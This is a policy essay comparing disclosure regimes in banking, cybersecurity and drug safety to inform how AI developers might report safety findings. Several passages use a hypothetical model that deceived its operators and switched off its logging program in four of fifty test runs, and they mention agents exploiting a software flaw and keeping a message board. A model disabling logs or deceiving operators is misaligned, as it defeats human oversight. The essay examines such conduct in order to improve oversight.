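In spring 2009, during the financial crisis, the Fed tested whether the 19 largest US bank holding companies could survive a deeper recession, and published the results for each one. Ten needed extra capital, about $75 billion in total, but no run followed. *The Information Value of the Stress Test* (Morgan, Peristiani and Savino, 2014) examined share prices around the announcement and found that investors had already worked out which banks would fall short, but not by how much. Shares fell further at banks with larger shortfalls than expected. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2017) also looked at later tests and found unusually large price movements and trading volumes when results came out, especially for riskier banks. They found no sign that publication had discouraged private analysts from doing their own research.

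Regulators could safely publish the 2009 stress test results partly because the Treasury had promised to supply any capital the banks could not raise themselves. The bad news came with a remedy, as it did when OpenAI described flaws it had already fixed in ChatGPT Agent.

These studies also cover only banks that took the tests. SVB would have faced its first supervisory stress test in 2024, because the rules gave growing banks a long transition period.

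In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish its stress test models and the method for designing its scenarios (Federal Reserve, 2026). It decided that public accountability was worth some risk that banks would adjust their portfolios to pass a test they had seen in advance. That risk is the usual objection to publishing tests, and it also gives the White House a reason to classify its AI benchmark.

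### Does secrecy prevent runs?

The main argument for keeping bank ratings secret is that publishing a warning can cause the failure it warns of. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million and holds loans worth $105 million if it keeps them, but only $90 million if it must sell them quickly. The bank can pay everyone as long as nobody panics. If all the depositors demand their money at once, it must sell the loans, and the last depositors to withdraw lose $10 million. A depositor who expects others to run should therefore withdraw first, and a published rating of 4 could be enough to start a run.

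During the Great Depression, newspapers published the names of some banks that had secretly borrowed from a government rescue agency. Sriya Anbil's *Managing Stigma during a Financial Crisis* (2018) found that the banks on the published lists lost 5 to 7 per cent more deposits than borrowers whose names had stayed secret. Because both groups had taken rescue loans, this comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of publicity than a comparison with healthy banks would.

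Supporters of secrecy also argue that bankers speak more openly to an examiner who will not publish what they say. SVB's record is not evidence for or against this, because examiners could legally inspect its books whether or not its managers were candid.

Critics reply that secrecy protects supervisors as well as banks. Outsiders who don't know about 31 open findings can't ask why they are still open. Secrecy also lets a weak bank keep attracting uninsured deposits from people who would leave if they knew what its examiners thought. When SVB failed, the government protected all its depositors, including those above the $250,000 limit, so the insurance fund bore losses that uninsured customers would otherwise have shared.

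The critics' case is stronger for publishing what the supervisor has done than for publishing its early doubts about a bank. For example, publishing the total number of overdue findings across all large banks would not start a run on any one of them.

### What carries over to AI

The argument that secrecy prevents runs mostly does not apply to AI. A frontier developer has investors and customers who may leave, but no depositors who can withdraw their money overnight, and a solvent developer would seldom fail because the public learned of one bad test. There are better reasons for secrecy in AI, since a report might help attackers or competitors, but they justify withholding particular details, not a regulator's whole opinion of a company.

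The rule that sharing a document with a supervisor does not waive privilege would need little change to cover AI developers. The public would lose almost nothing, because the document would have stayed privileged if the company had never shared it. Congress or a state legislature would have to name the agencies the rule covers, and a state law alone could not guarantee that the privilege survives in every federal case.

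A right of entry would make a much larger difference. An examiner inside the hypothetical developer could see that its engineers had run the logging test fifty times, so the company could not pass for one that had never run it. In Dye's model, silence is profitable because outsiders can't distinguish informed companies from uninformed ones. No American AI agency has a right of entry, so officials depend largely on what developers choose to send them.

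Inspection also takes people. The Fed had 20 supervisors on SVB alone by 2021, and they still acted too slowly. The US testing centre's $10 million a year has to cover the whole AI industry.

Bank examiners have another advantage that no law could give an AI agency. They can compare more than four thousand banks on measures such as capital ratios, which mean roughly the same thing at each bank, and they can check old ratings against thousands of past failures. Even so, SVB looked safe on a standard measure of stable funding, which did not account for most of its deposits being in large uninsured accounts. An AI official who learns that a model deceived its operators in four runs out of fifty has no such history for judging that result. Another developer's test may use different instructions and a different definition of deception, and nobody knows what rate of deception in a test precedes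 a disaster outside it.

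## What does the sharing of software vulnerabilities with governments show?

Officials who deal with software security, like those who deal with AI, mostly have to wait for somebody to tell them about a problem, whereas bank examiners can go into a bank and look for one. Auditors have counted how many organisations used one of the US government's confidential channels for reporting software security problems, which gives some evidence of how well it worked.

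Companies report three kinds of information. A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could exploit. An indicator is a sign of an attack, such as the internet address it came from. An incident report describes a breach the company has suffered. Incident reports are usually the most awkward to send because they expose the company's own failure, whereas an indicator mostly describes the attacker and a vulnerability is often in somebody else's product.

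### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

Security researchers and software makers have developed a routine for handling flaws, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. It usually goes as follows:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the software's maker, or to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University if many makers are affected.
2. The maker reproduces the flaw and judges how serious it is.
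3. Both sides keep quiet for an agreed period, the embargo, while the maker writes and tests a repair.
4. The maker releases the repair and a public notice, usually with an entry in CVE, the standard catalogue of known flaws.
5. Users install the repair.

The embargo has a deadline so that the software's maker cannot delay indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws, normally allows 90 days, and the CERT Coordination Center allows 45. After that, they may publish the flaw even if no fix exists.

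Once a software maker publishes a repair, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw, then attack computers that don't yet have the repair. Microsoft repaired a serious flaw in Windows in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disable more than 200,000 computers whose owners had not installed the repair, including many in British hospitals.

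OpenAI took the first step of this routine when it told JFrog about the flaw that its agents had exploited. A software maker can repair a flaw without knowing who found it, so such a report can leave out that an AI found it, which is the fact that would matter most to a government.

The routine works only if somebody can fix the problem within a few months. The hypothetical developer whose model switched off its log in four of fifty runs has no outside company to send the finding to and may not know how to repair the model, so an embargo on the finding would have no natural end.

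### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Act to encourage companies to share cyber threat indicators with the government and with each other. The act defines these indicators to include security vulnerabilities and methods of defeating a security control, according to *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020), a report by the inspector general, or internal auditor, of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Sharing is voluntary, and a company must first remove personal information that is not directly related to the threat.

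In return, the act provides several protections:

- Nobody can successfully sue a company for sharing indicators in the way the act prescribes.
- Competitors that exchange indicators for security purposes do not break antitrust law.
- Shared indicators are exempt from federal and state public-records laws.
- Sharing does not waive legal privilege or trade-secret protection.
- Regulators may not use a shared indicator to take enforcement action against a company's lawful activities, though they may use it to inform new cybersecurity rules.

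The government may use what it receives only for listed purposes, such as defending computer systems, preventing deaths and prosecuting certain crimes. The sharing system also lets companies submit information anonymously, according to FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*. The act therefore offers companies much more protection than California's SB 53 does.

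### How many organisations shared

In 2016 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) opened a free service called Automated Indicator Sharing, which lets members' computers exchange cyber threat indicators in real time. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives figures for the service's first years.

| Year | Non-federal participants | Federal participants | Indicators shared (millions) |
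|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 155 | 33 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 219 | 33 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 223 | 45 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 252 | 52 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 129 | 21 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 117 | 18 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 71 | 17 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 87 | 18 | 10.3 |

Most of these participants only received indicators, so they could benefit from the service without telling the government anything. The inspector general's 2020 audit found that 2 of 188 participants sent indicators to CISA in 2017, and 9 of 252 in 2018.

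The number of indicators is a poor measure of how willing companies were to share. The number fell sharply in 2022 because one federal agency, which had supplied about nine million, stopped taking part. It recovered in 2024 mainly because one cybersecurity platform joined in March and supplied 89 per cent of the indicators in the collection open to all participants. The totals may also be inaccurate. CISA could not support its figures for 2019 and 2020 when auditors asked, according to DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022).

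Two-thirds of the non-federal participants had left by 2024, even though the legal protections stayed in force throughout these years. The inspector general mostly blames CISA for failing to recruit and keep members. FedScoop reports that CISA stopped promoting the service in May 2022 without explanation, and that at least one major organisation had to discover it on its own. But the number of non-federal participants had already halved in 2021, so the pause in promotion explains at most part of the decline.

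The service was also not very useful to many members. In the 2020 audit, 11 of the 17 participants interviewed complained that indicators came without enough context to act on, and some had received false alarms. CISA had no dedicated staff for the service in 2017 and 2018, and by 2018 the service's manager spent only a fifth of her time on it. Ten private participants told the inspector general in 2025 that they found the service useful, but the auditors had approached 135 organisations, and satisfied members may have been more likely to reply.

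Organisations that left could still exchange indicators through industry groups or commercial products, so the figures overstate how much companies kept to themselves.

Some companies were afraid to share information despite the act. IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), a review by seven federal inspectors general, cites the Justice Department as saying that some companies expect cooperation with law enforcement to hurt their business or cause trouble with regulators. Some also believe that sharing could break antitrust law, although the act expressly exempts it. The review does not estimate how many companies hold these beliefs.

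Little evidence supports the companies' fear of prosecutors. Senior prosecutors who review computer-intrusion cases generally could not recall any in which information shared under the act had served as evidence. The Justice Department does not count such cases, so their recollections are the best evidence available. They suggest that a government can keep its promise for years and still not convince every company that it will.

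### What happened when the protections lapsed

The act expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it in November with a stopgap that ran to 30 January 2026, and has since extended it for short periods. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports a second lapse. The latest extension runs to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

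A longer renewal has support in both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked it. He wants to attach an amendment that would stop officials from pressing social-media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). In November, business groups asked Congress to include a ten-year renewal in the annual defence bill instead (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026).

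Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing since the act's original expiry. Daniel wants Congress to renew the act, so he had no reason to play down the damage. But he was describing companies that were already used to sharing, and they could reasonably expect Congress to restore the protections. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations that had not yet started to share.

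An AI developer considering its first report is in the same position as those newcomers. Information that companies share while the act is in force stays protected after the act expires, but a developer's lawyers can't promise that a report made next month will be protected. The government faces the same uncertainty. When it cited the act in October to withhold its AI testing framework, the act was due to expire in six weeks.

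### Compulsory reporting in three jurisdictions

Governments have also tried making reports compulsory. The American, European and Chinese rules differ most in what companies have to report.

In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires companies in fields such as energy and health care to tell CISA about a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026). These duties begin only once CISA has issued a detailed rule. CISA missed its legal deadline for the rule and sent a final version to the White House on 1 October 2026 (Paubox, *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House*, 2026), where it was still awaiting review on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*,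 2026). No company has to report under the act yet, so its unusually strong use restriction and privilege clause have never covered a compulsory report.

Companies complain that the existing rules overlap. *GAO report spotlights industry's concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations* (Geller, 2026) describes a federal audit in which representatives of three infrastructure sectors listed conflicting and redundant requirements. The law firm Wiley argues in *IG Report Finds Cyber Info Sharing Works but Barriers Remain* that differing definitions and report formats could hamper the new duty, as similar barriers hampered voluntary sharing. Wiley advises companies that would have to comply, but frontier developers could soon have the same complaint, with three state laws, the EU's rules and a voluntary federal framework to follow.

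Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers to report a flaw in their product once they learn that a malicious actor is exploiting it. The Act covers almost any product that contains software and connects to a device or network. Makers must send an early warning within 24 hours, fuller details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. They must also report severe incidents that affect a product's security, with the same first two deadlines. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

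The reports go through a single platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team then passes them to its counterparts wherever the product is on sale, though it may delay this for security reasons. More than 50 security experts objected to an earlier draft in 2023, partly because so many offices would hold details of unrepaired flaws. To take an invented figure, suppose each office has a 2 per cent chance of leaking a report before the repair is ready. If ENISA and all 27 national teams hold the report, the risk of at least one leak is 43 per cent.

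China requires the most disclosure. Under a rule in force since September 2021, a maker of network products must report any flaw it learns of to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours, even if nobody has exploited it. The rule also forbids sharing details of an unpublished flaw with any foreign organisation or individual except the product's maker.

In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program used worldwide. The engineer reported the flaw to the American foundation that maintains the program, which was the correct first step in coordinated disclosure. In December the ministry suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry.

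| Regime | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US act of 2015 | Nothing; sharing is voluntary | None | CISA, other agencies or other companies | In force until 11 December |
| US act of 2022 | Substantial incident or ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 for a ransom | CISA | No final rule yet |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Exploited flaw or severe incident | 24 hours, then 72 | National response team and ENISA | In force since 11 September |
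| Chinese rule of 2021 | Any flaw in the company's product | 48 hours | Industry ministry | In force |

None of these rules clearly requires the developer to report the four bad runs. No attacker exploited the model, and the developer's services kept running. Chinese officials might call the behaviour a flaw in a product, but the developer has not released the model.

### When the recipient also spies

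A government that learns of an unknown software flaw can tell the maker or use the flaw to break into other people's computers. The United States decides between these options through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in 2017. An agency that finds or obtains a new flaw submits it to a secretariat run by the National Security Agency (NSA), which notifies the other agencies. Those with an interest have five working days to say whether they agree with the submitting agency's proposal to disclose the flaw or keep it secret. If they can't settle a disagreement, a board drawn from ten departments and agencies decides, by vote if necessary. The board weighs how many people use the software, how likely an attacker is to find the flaw, and how valuable the flaw is for intelligence. Each year it reviews the flaws the government has kept secret.

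The procedure is sensible as written, but outsiders cannot tell how well it works. In the 2023 fiscal year, the government disclosed 39 flaws through it, including ten it had considered in earlier years and kept secret. It did not say how many it was still keeping secret. The charter also lets agreements with outside partners limit what the government may disclose, so a confidentiality clause can prevent a software maker from learning about a flaw.

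The NSA knew for years about the flaw behind the WannaCry attack and built a tool to exploit it. It told Microsoft about the flaw only after somebody had stolen the tool. The thieves published the tool a month after Microsoft fixed the flaw, and North Korean hackers then used it in the attack.

A company that shares a vulnerability under the 2015 act has some protection against the government using it to spy, since spying is not on the act's list of permitted uses. But the company would probably never find out if an agency ignored the list, because any evidence would be classified.

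China's rule gives companies more reason for concern. *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, a think tank, found that the industry ministry shares vulnerability reports with the national computer emergency centre, whose partners include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese state hackers had been using more previously unknown flaws, and judged that the increase probably reflected the rule's first full year.

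The evidence for the route these reports take is fairly strong, since it comes largely from the Chinese bodies' own public documents. The evidence that the reports were used in attacks is weaker, because Chinese hackers might have found more flaws by themselves that year, and neither study traced a particular compulsory report to a particular attack. Still, the route alone may be enough to make a company less candid. It can report late, report vaguely or avoid looking for flaws in products it sells in China.

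### Reporting a model's hacking ability

American AI developers who want to report their models' cyber capabilities also have to deal with the NSA. The law firm Mayer Brown explains that the agency's director decides which models the June 2026 order covers. The NSA therefore helps to assess models that it might want to use for hacking.

An AI developer could disclose two things to a government agency: flaws that its model has found in other companies' software, and the model's general ability to find and exploit such flaws. The flaws can go through coordinated disclosure, and a careful developer would tell the software makers before or at the same time as the agency, so that the agency had little time to exploit the flaws. General ability is harder to handle because no software maker can repair it. The equities process, which the government uses to decide whether to disclose a flaw or exploit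 it, covers individual flaws. It has no counterpart for deciding whether the government should warn people about a model's ability or use it.

This conflict of interest can also encourage disclosure. A developer that wants government contracts may be glad to show the NSA how well its model hacks, and might even exaggerate. Its foreign customers, however, may dislike learning that an American spy agency had the model first. The deception finding would not help the developer win contracts, so officials could hear much more about the abilities they want than about the model's faults.

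It is unclear whether the 2015 act would protect either kind of report. Daniel told Roll Call that its definitions could arguably cover much of what companies need to share about AI, but that Congress should update them. The hypothetical developer could argue that its report on the four runs counts as a cyber threat indicator, because its model disabled a logging program, which resembles a "method of defeating a security control". If so, the report would be exempt from records requests, the company would keep its privilege, and regulators could not use the report against the company's lawful activities. An opponent would reply that Congress was thinking of attackers, not of a company's own software misbehaving in a test. A cautious lawyer would not rely on the developer's argument, particularly with the act so close to expiry.

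### The clearinghouse and the backlog

The June order also directed the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with companies that volunteered to join. It is meant to coordinate how flaws are found, fixed and disclosed, according to Austin and Barsky (2026), in *Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight*. The White House launched the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle.

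SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that officials did not specify at the launch which agency would run Gold Eagle day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Both details matter a great deal to a company deciding what to send. A report sent to the NSA would reach an agency that carries out attacks as well as defending against them, whereas CISA's main job is defence.

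Gold Eagle cannot order anyone to fix software flaws. In *White House bets on AI clearinghouse to close gap*, Hsiao (2026) writes that analysts were already asking whether it could get flaws fixed, rather than whether it could find more. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reports that experts called the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide which patches to install first.

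Many widely used programs depend on a few volunteers, and AI can find flaws much faster than they can check the reports and write repairs. If AI models found 5,000 flaws, for example, and the volunteers had time to repair only 200, attackers could still exploit the other 4,800.

Confidentiality does not solve this problem and may make it worse. Users who don't know about a flaw cannot switch off the affected program or choose another one while they wait for a fix. If Gold Eagle gathers reports faster than maintainers can act on them, the government will hold a growing list of ways into other people's computers, which would be valuable to its own spies and to any foreign service that stole it.

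## What does the monitoring of drug safety show?

A report about a drug usually describes one sick patient, and nobody can be sure that the drug caused the illness, whereas a software maker can usually reproduce a reported flaw. Pharmacovigilance, the tracking of harm from medicines in use, relies on large numbers of these reports because trials before approval are often too small to reveal rare reactions. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only a 26 per cent chance of including even one case. Researchers have also measured how many reports never arrive and how many arrive late, which nobody has yet been able to do for AI.

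### From the patient to the regulator

Suppose a woman taking a new arthritis drug has a heart attack and her doctor suspects the drug. In the United States, the doctor may tell the drug's maker or the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, but has no legal duty to tell either. A company that learns of the case must report it to the FDA within 15 calendar days if the reaction is serious and unexpected, even if the company doubts that the drug caused it. According to AJMC, a managed-care journal, a reaction is serious if it involves death, danger to life, hospital treatment, disability or a birth defect, and unexpected if the drug's label does not mention it.

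The EU, Canada, Japan and China have the same 15-day deadline, according to *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*, a comparison of five regulators. China also requires a preliminary notice within 24 hours if a patient dies, so its officials learn of deaths sooner, though with less information. The rules differ more for mild reactions. Companies must report each mild European case within 90 days, but elsewhere they can include such cases in periodic summaries of a drug's safety record.

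Regulators also check whether companies pass on the complaints they receive, and inspectors can compare those complaints with the reports a company has sent. A company that sells medicines in the EU must appoint a qualified person who lives there to be responsible for its safety monitoring. If a similar rule had applied to OpenAI, the team that noticed the agents' message board in May 2026 would at least have known whom to tell.

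Much of this information becomes public. Anyone can search the FDA's and the EU's case databases, which leave out patients' names. But the FDA has traditionally kept detailed trial data and its letters refusing to approve drugs confidential. BuzzFeed had to sue under the Freedom of Information Act to get a list of 938 deaths in a trial of the heart drug ticagrelor. *Infections Deaths in the PLATO Trial* describes how outside researchers then compared some of the entries with records from the clinics.

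### Finding a signal

A regulator can learn almost nothing from a single heart attack in an arthritis patient, so analysts look for reactions that appear unusually often in reports about one drug. One simple measure, the proportional reporting ratio, is the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular reaction, divided by the same share for all other drugs.

| | Heart attacks | Other reactions | All reports |
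|---|---|---|---|
| Arthritis drug | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 100 | 98,900 | 99,000 |

Ratio = (20 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (100 ÷ 99,000) ≈ 19.8

Heart attacks make up 2 per cent of the arthritis drug's reports and about 0.1 per cent of other reports. Analysts often treat a ratio of 2 or more between two such shares as a signal that deserves investigation, if it is based on at least three cases and a statistical test suggests that chance is an unlikely explanation.

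The ratio does not show that the drug causes heart attacks. People with arthritis tend to be older, and older people have more heart attacks whatever they take. The database does not record how many people took the drug, so the ratio would be the same whether the 20 cases came from ten thousand patients or ten million. The ratio also changes with what people choose to report, even if the drug's real risk stays the same. If lawyers file 30 more reports about old heart attacks, the ratio rises to about 48. If doctors instead send 4,000 reports of mild nausea, it falls to about 4.

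The method works only because the reporting threshold is low. Suppose companies reported only cases with strong evidence against the drug, and one report in twenty met this standard. The arthritis drug would have one heart attack among 50 reports, and the other drugs would have five among 4,950. The ratio would still be 19.8, but it would depend on a single patient, so no sensible regulator would act on it. The AI laws in California, New York and Illinois set a much higher threshold, so officials are unlikely to receive enough reports to see a pattern.

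### Reactions that nobody reports

Even with a low threshold, most reactions never enter a database. In *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study had looked intensively for reactions among patients, and Hazell and Shakir calculated the share that had not reached the official reporting system. The median share was 94 per cent, and the middle half of the estimates lay between 82 and 98 per cent.

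Serious reactions often go unreported too. In 19 studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median share that went unreported was still 85 per cent. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a condition that destroys the skin and often kills. Only 4 per cent of the cases were reported to the national monitoring programme. The same review cites an Australian hospital that reported 71.6 per cent of its severe skin reactions, so much higher reporting rates are possible.

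These figures mostly reflect the habits of doctors and nurses, who usually have no financial reason to protect a drug. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated an earlier review, which had found that under-reporting was strongly related to what health professionals knew and thought about reporting. An engineer who assumes that a gap in a log means a program crashed is much like a doctor who blames a heart attack on age. An AI regulator that receives few reports should not assume either that developers are hiding things or that nothing is going wrong.

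Under-reporting distorts the ratio when people leave out one kind of reaction, or reactions to one drug, more than others. If they instead fail to report 94 per cent of every kind of reaction to every drug, the shares stay the same.

Official warnings can speed up the reporting of drug reactions. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* measured the time between the start of a reaction and the FDA's receipt of a report, for previously unknown reactions to three drugs. After the FDA issued advisories, the median time fell from about 328 days to 16 for the antibiotic telithromycin, from 173 to 57 for varenicline, which helps people stop smoking, and from 238 to 87 for the diabetes drug exenatide. People presumably find it easier to recognise a reaction once somebody has described it. The AI developers that reported break-ins after OpenAI did may likewise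 have found them easier to recognise.

### Late reports from companies

A drug company has more to lose from a report than a doctor does. In *Drug manufacturers' delayed disclosure of serious and unexpected adverse events*, Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic (2015) examined reports from January 2004 to June 2014 that companies had to send the FDA within 15 days. Of more than 1.6 million reports, 160,383 (9.94 per cent) arrived late, according to Medical Xpress' *Some adverse drug events not reported by manufacturers to FDA* (2015). Reports of deaths were more likely to be late than other reports.

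Ma and colleagues suggest that companies may simply take longer to verify a death, although the rules give them no extra time to do so. The data cannot show whether companies were checking carefully or were reluctant to report. They also include only reports that the FDA eventually received, and so exclude any cases that companies never sent.

Companies can also avoid the deadline by classifying a serious reaction as minor. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Drug manufacturers delay reporting serious adverse events* mentions warning letters accusing manufacturers of this, and *Why are there deadly drugs?* refers to documented cases of companies disguising the nature of the reactions they reported. A developer could likewise call the four bad runs logging errors.

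Still, nine in ten reports arrived on time, even though companies risked little by being late. Rita Redberg, then the editor of the journal that published the study, noted that the FDA had disciplined no company for missing the deadline. The consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills said that the agency can withdraw a drug's approval if its maker fails to report reactions, and urged it to punish the worst offenders as a deterrent.

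### Refusal letters and press releases

When the FDA decides that it cannot approve a drug in its present form, it sends the company a "complete response letter" that explains why. Until 2025 the FDA generally kept these letters confidential, and companies decided what to tell the public about them. Six FDA staff members, who could read the letters, compared them with what the companies had told the public.

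In *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs*, Lurie and colleagues (2015) examined all 61 applications for which the FDA's drug centre first issued a letter declining approval between August 2008 and June 2013. They divided each letter and press release into separate statements and checked which ones matched. Gaffney (2015) explains in *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency When Drugs are Rejected* that a letter objecting to a drug's safety, effectiveness and manufacturing would count as three statements.

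| Finding | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Letters with no press release | 11 of 61 | 18% |
| Letters whose press release matched none of the FDA's statements | 13 of 61 | 21% |
| FDA statements that appeared in a press release | 93 of 687 | 14% |
| Safety statements that appeared | 22 of 150 | 15% |
| Effectiveness statements that appeared | 30 of 191 | 16% |
| Requests for a new safety or effectiveness trial that appeared | 19 of 32 | 59% |
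| Higher death rates among treated patients that appeared | 1 of 7 | 14% |

Karst and Torrente (2015), who write for a food and drug law blog, object in *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions* that the study did not establish how many of the 687 statements were material, meaning important enough that investors needed to know. They also point out that the FDA had wanted to publish the letters for years and so had an interest in the result. The point about materiality is fair, since the 14 per cent figure counts minor and major objections equally. But it hardly applies to the higher death rates, which six of the seven companies left out.

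Companies disclosed even less about an earlier kind of refusal, in which the FDA finds an application too deficient to review. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) found that companies had disclosed 16 of 103 such letters and 35 of the 644 reasons in them. Most of those reasons were scientific.

Lurie and colleagues covered every initial refusal in their period, so their results, unlike most of the evidence about AI developers, do not depend on which companies let reviewers in or got sued. But they measured what companies left out of their public statements about the FDA's letters, all of which the FDA already knew. The study shows how a company can take advantage of a regulator's silence. If the hypothetical developer told an agency in confidence about the four bad runs, it could still announce publicly that its safety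 testing had gone well, and officials who knew better might feel unable to correct it.

### Publishing the letters

The FDA began publishing its refusal letters in July 2025, starting with more than 200. In September it released 89 more and promised to publish new ones promptly, with company names but without trade secrets or other confidential commercial information.

The policy has been unstable ever since. In April 2026 a law firm acting for an unnamed drug company petitioned the FDA to involve companies more, and pointed to confidential details in letters the agency had already published. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Pauses Real-Time Release of Drug Rejection Letters* (2026) reports that the FDA stopped releasing letters that month. Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters* (2026) reports that the agency published 14 more in July, days after confirming the pause.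 In November, Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026) reported that the FDA seemed to have stopped again.

Some of the obstacles are legal. Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, argues that publishing letters about unapproved drugs breaks the FDA's own regulations, according to RAPS's *Expert: FDA’s real-time release of CRLs may violate law*. The FDA has proposed a rule to settle the matter. Redacting the letters also takes work. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, decided against publishing them and later said the problem had been staff time rather than industry objections, according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*.

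Publishing the FDA's refusal letters may already have made companies more open. Debevoise's *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026), a law firm's briefing, warns companies that investors and regulators can now compare their statements with the FDA's reasons. Analysts told BioSpace, for *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*, that companies had begun to give more detail. In February 2026, for example, Disc Medicine published the letter it had received when it announced the refusal. One of the analysts, Ritu Baral, had not seen any formal study of the effect, so this remains an impression. Steven Grossman, a consultant, expects companies and the FDA to write their documents differently now that the public will read the letters. The letters might then contain less of what officials think, much as US bank enforcement orders gained boilerplate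 once regulators had to publish them.

### The device reports that stayed out of sight

Makers of medical devices report to the FDA under a broader rule than any of the AI laws. They must report any death or serious injury that a device may have caused, and any harmless malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again, according to *Descriptive analysis of postmarket surveillance data for hip implants*. Under a similar rule, the hypothetical developer might have to report its four bad runs even though they did no harm. It would have to judge whether a model that disabled its log again, perhaps outside a test, would be likely to cause serious harm.

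The FDA puts device reports in a public database called MAUDE. *Safety reporting of Essure medical device* notes that the public version leaves out trade secrets and some other details. From the late 1990s, the FDA also let some makers report well-known problems in periodic summaries that did not go into the database.

In 2019 the journalist Christina Jewett revealed the scale of this programme in Kaiser Health News. In 2016 the public database had received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue during operations, while the FDA had received nearly 10,000 reports of stapler malfunctions through the summary programme. A former FDA commissioner said he had known nothing about the programme. The FDA ended it in 2019 and released records of about 5.7 million incidents going back to 1999.

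The makers had reported the incidents to the regulator. The programme had a sensible purpose, since thousands of separate reports about a familiar problem take time to process and officials learn little from them. But a surgeon who checked the public database for 2016 would have found less than 1 per cent of the stapler reports. Anyone who calculated a reporting ratio from the public data could have missed the problem or badly underestimated it.

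California's confidential summaries of internal AI use could hide a common problem in the same way. If several developers reported that their models had disabled logs, each might think its own case was unusual.

### Vioxx

The painkiller Vioxx shows how litigation can reveal what a company knew. The FDA approved the drug in May 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it on 30 September 2004, after a clinical trial had convinced even the company that the drug could harm the heart. By then doctors had prescribed it to more than 80 million patients, according to *Author's Reply* (Kravitz, 2006).

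The FDA had known of a possible problem for years. In February 2001 it prepared two reports on heart and circulatory reactions that might be linked to the drug. Scientists urged it to ask for more safety trials, but it required only precautions on the label, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. The supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank also responded cautiously to a warning.

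But the FDA did not have everything that Merck had. In April 2001, Merck staff combined the results of two trials testing whether Vioxx could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease, and found that significantly more patients had died on Vioxx than on a placebo. *Reporting bias in medical research* says that Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal found this analysis among documents released in litigation, and that Merck neither gave it to the FDA nor published it promptly. Articles about the two trials gave figures for deaths but no statistical tests of them, and described the drug as "well tolerated".

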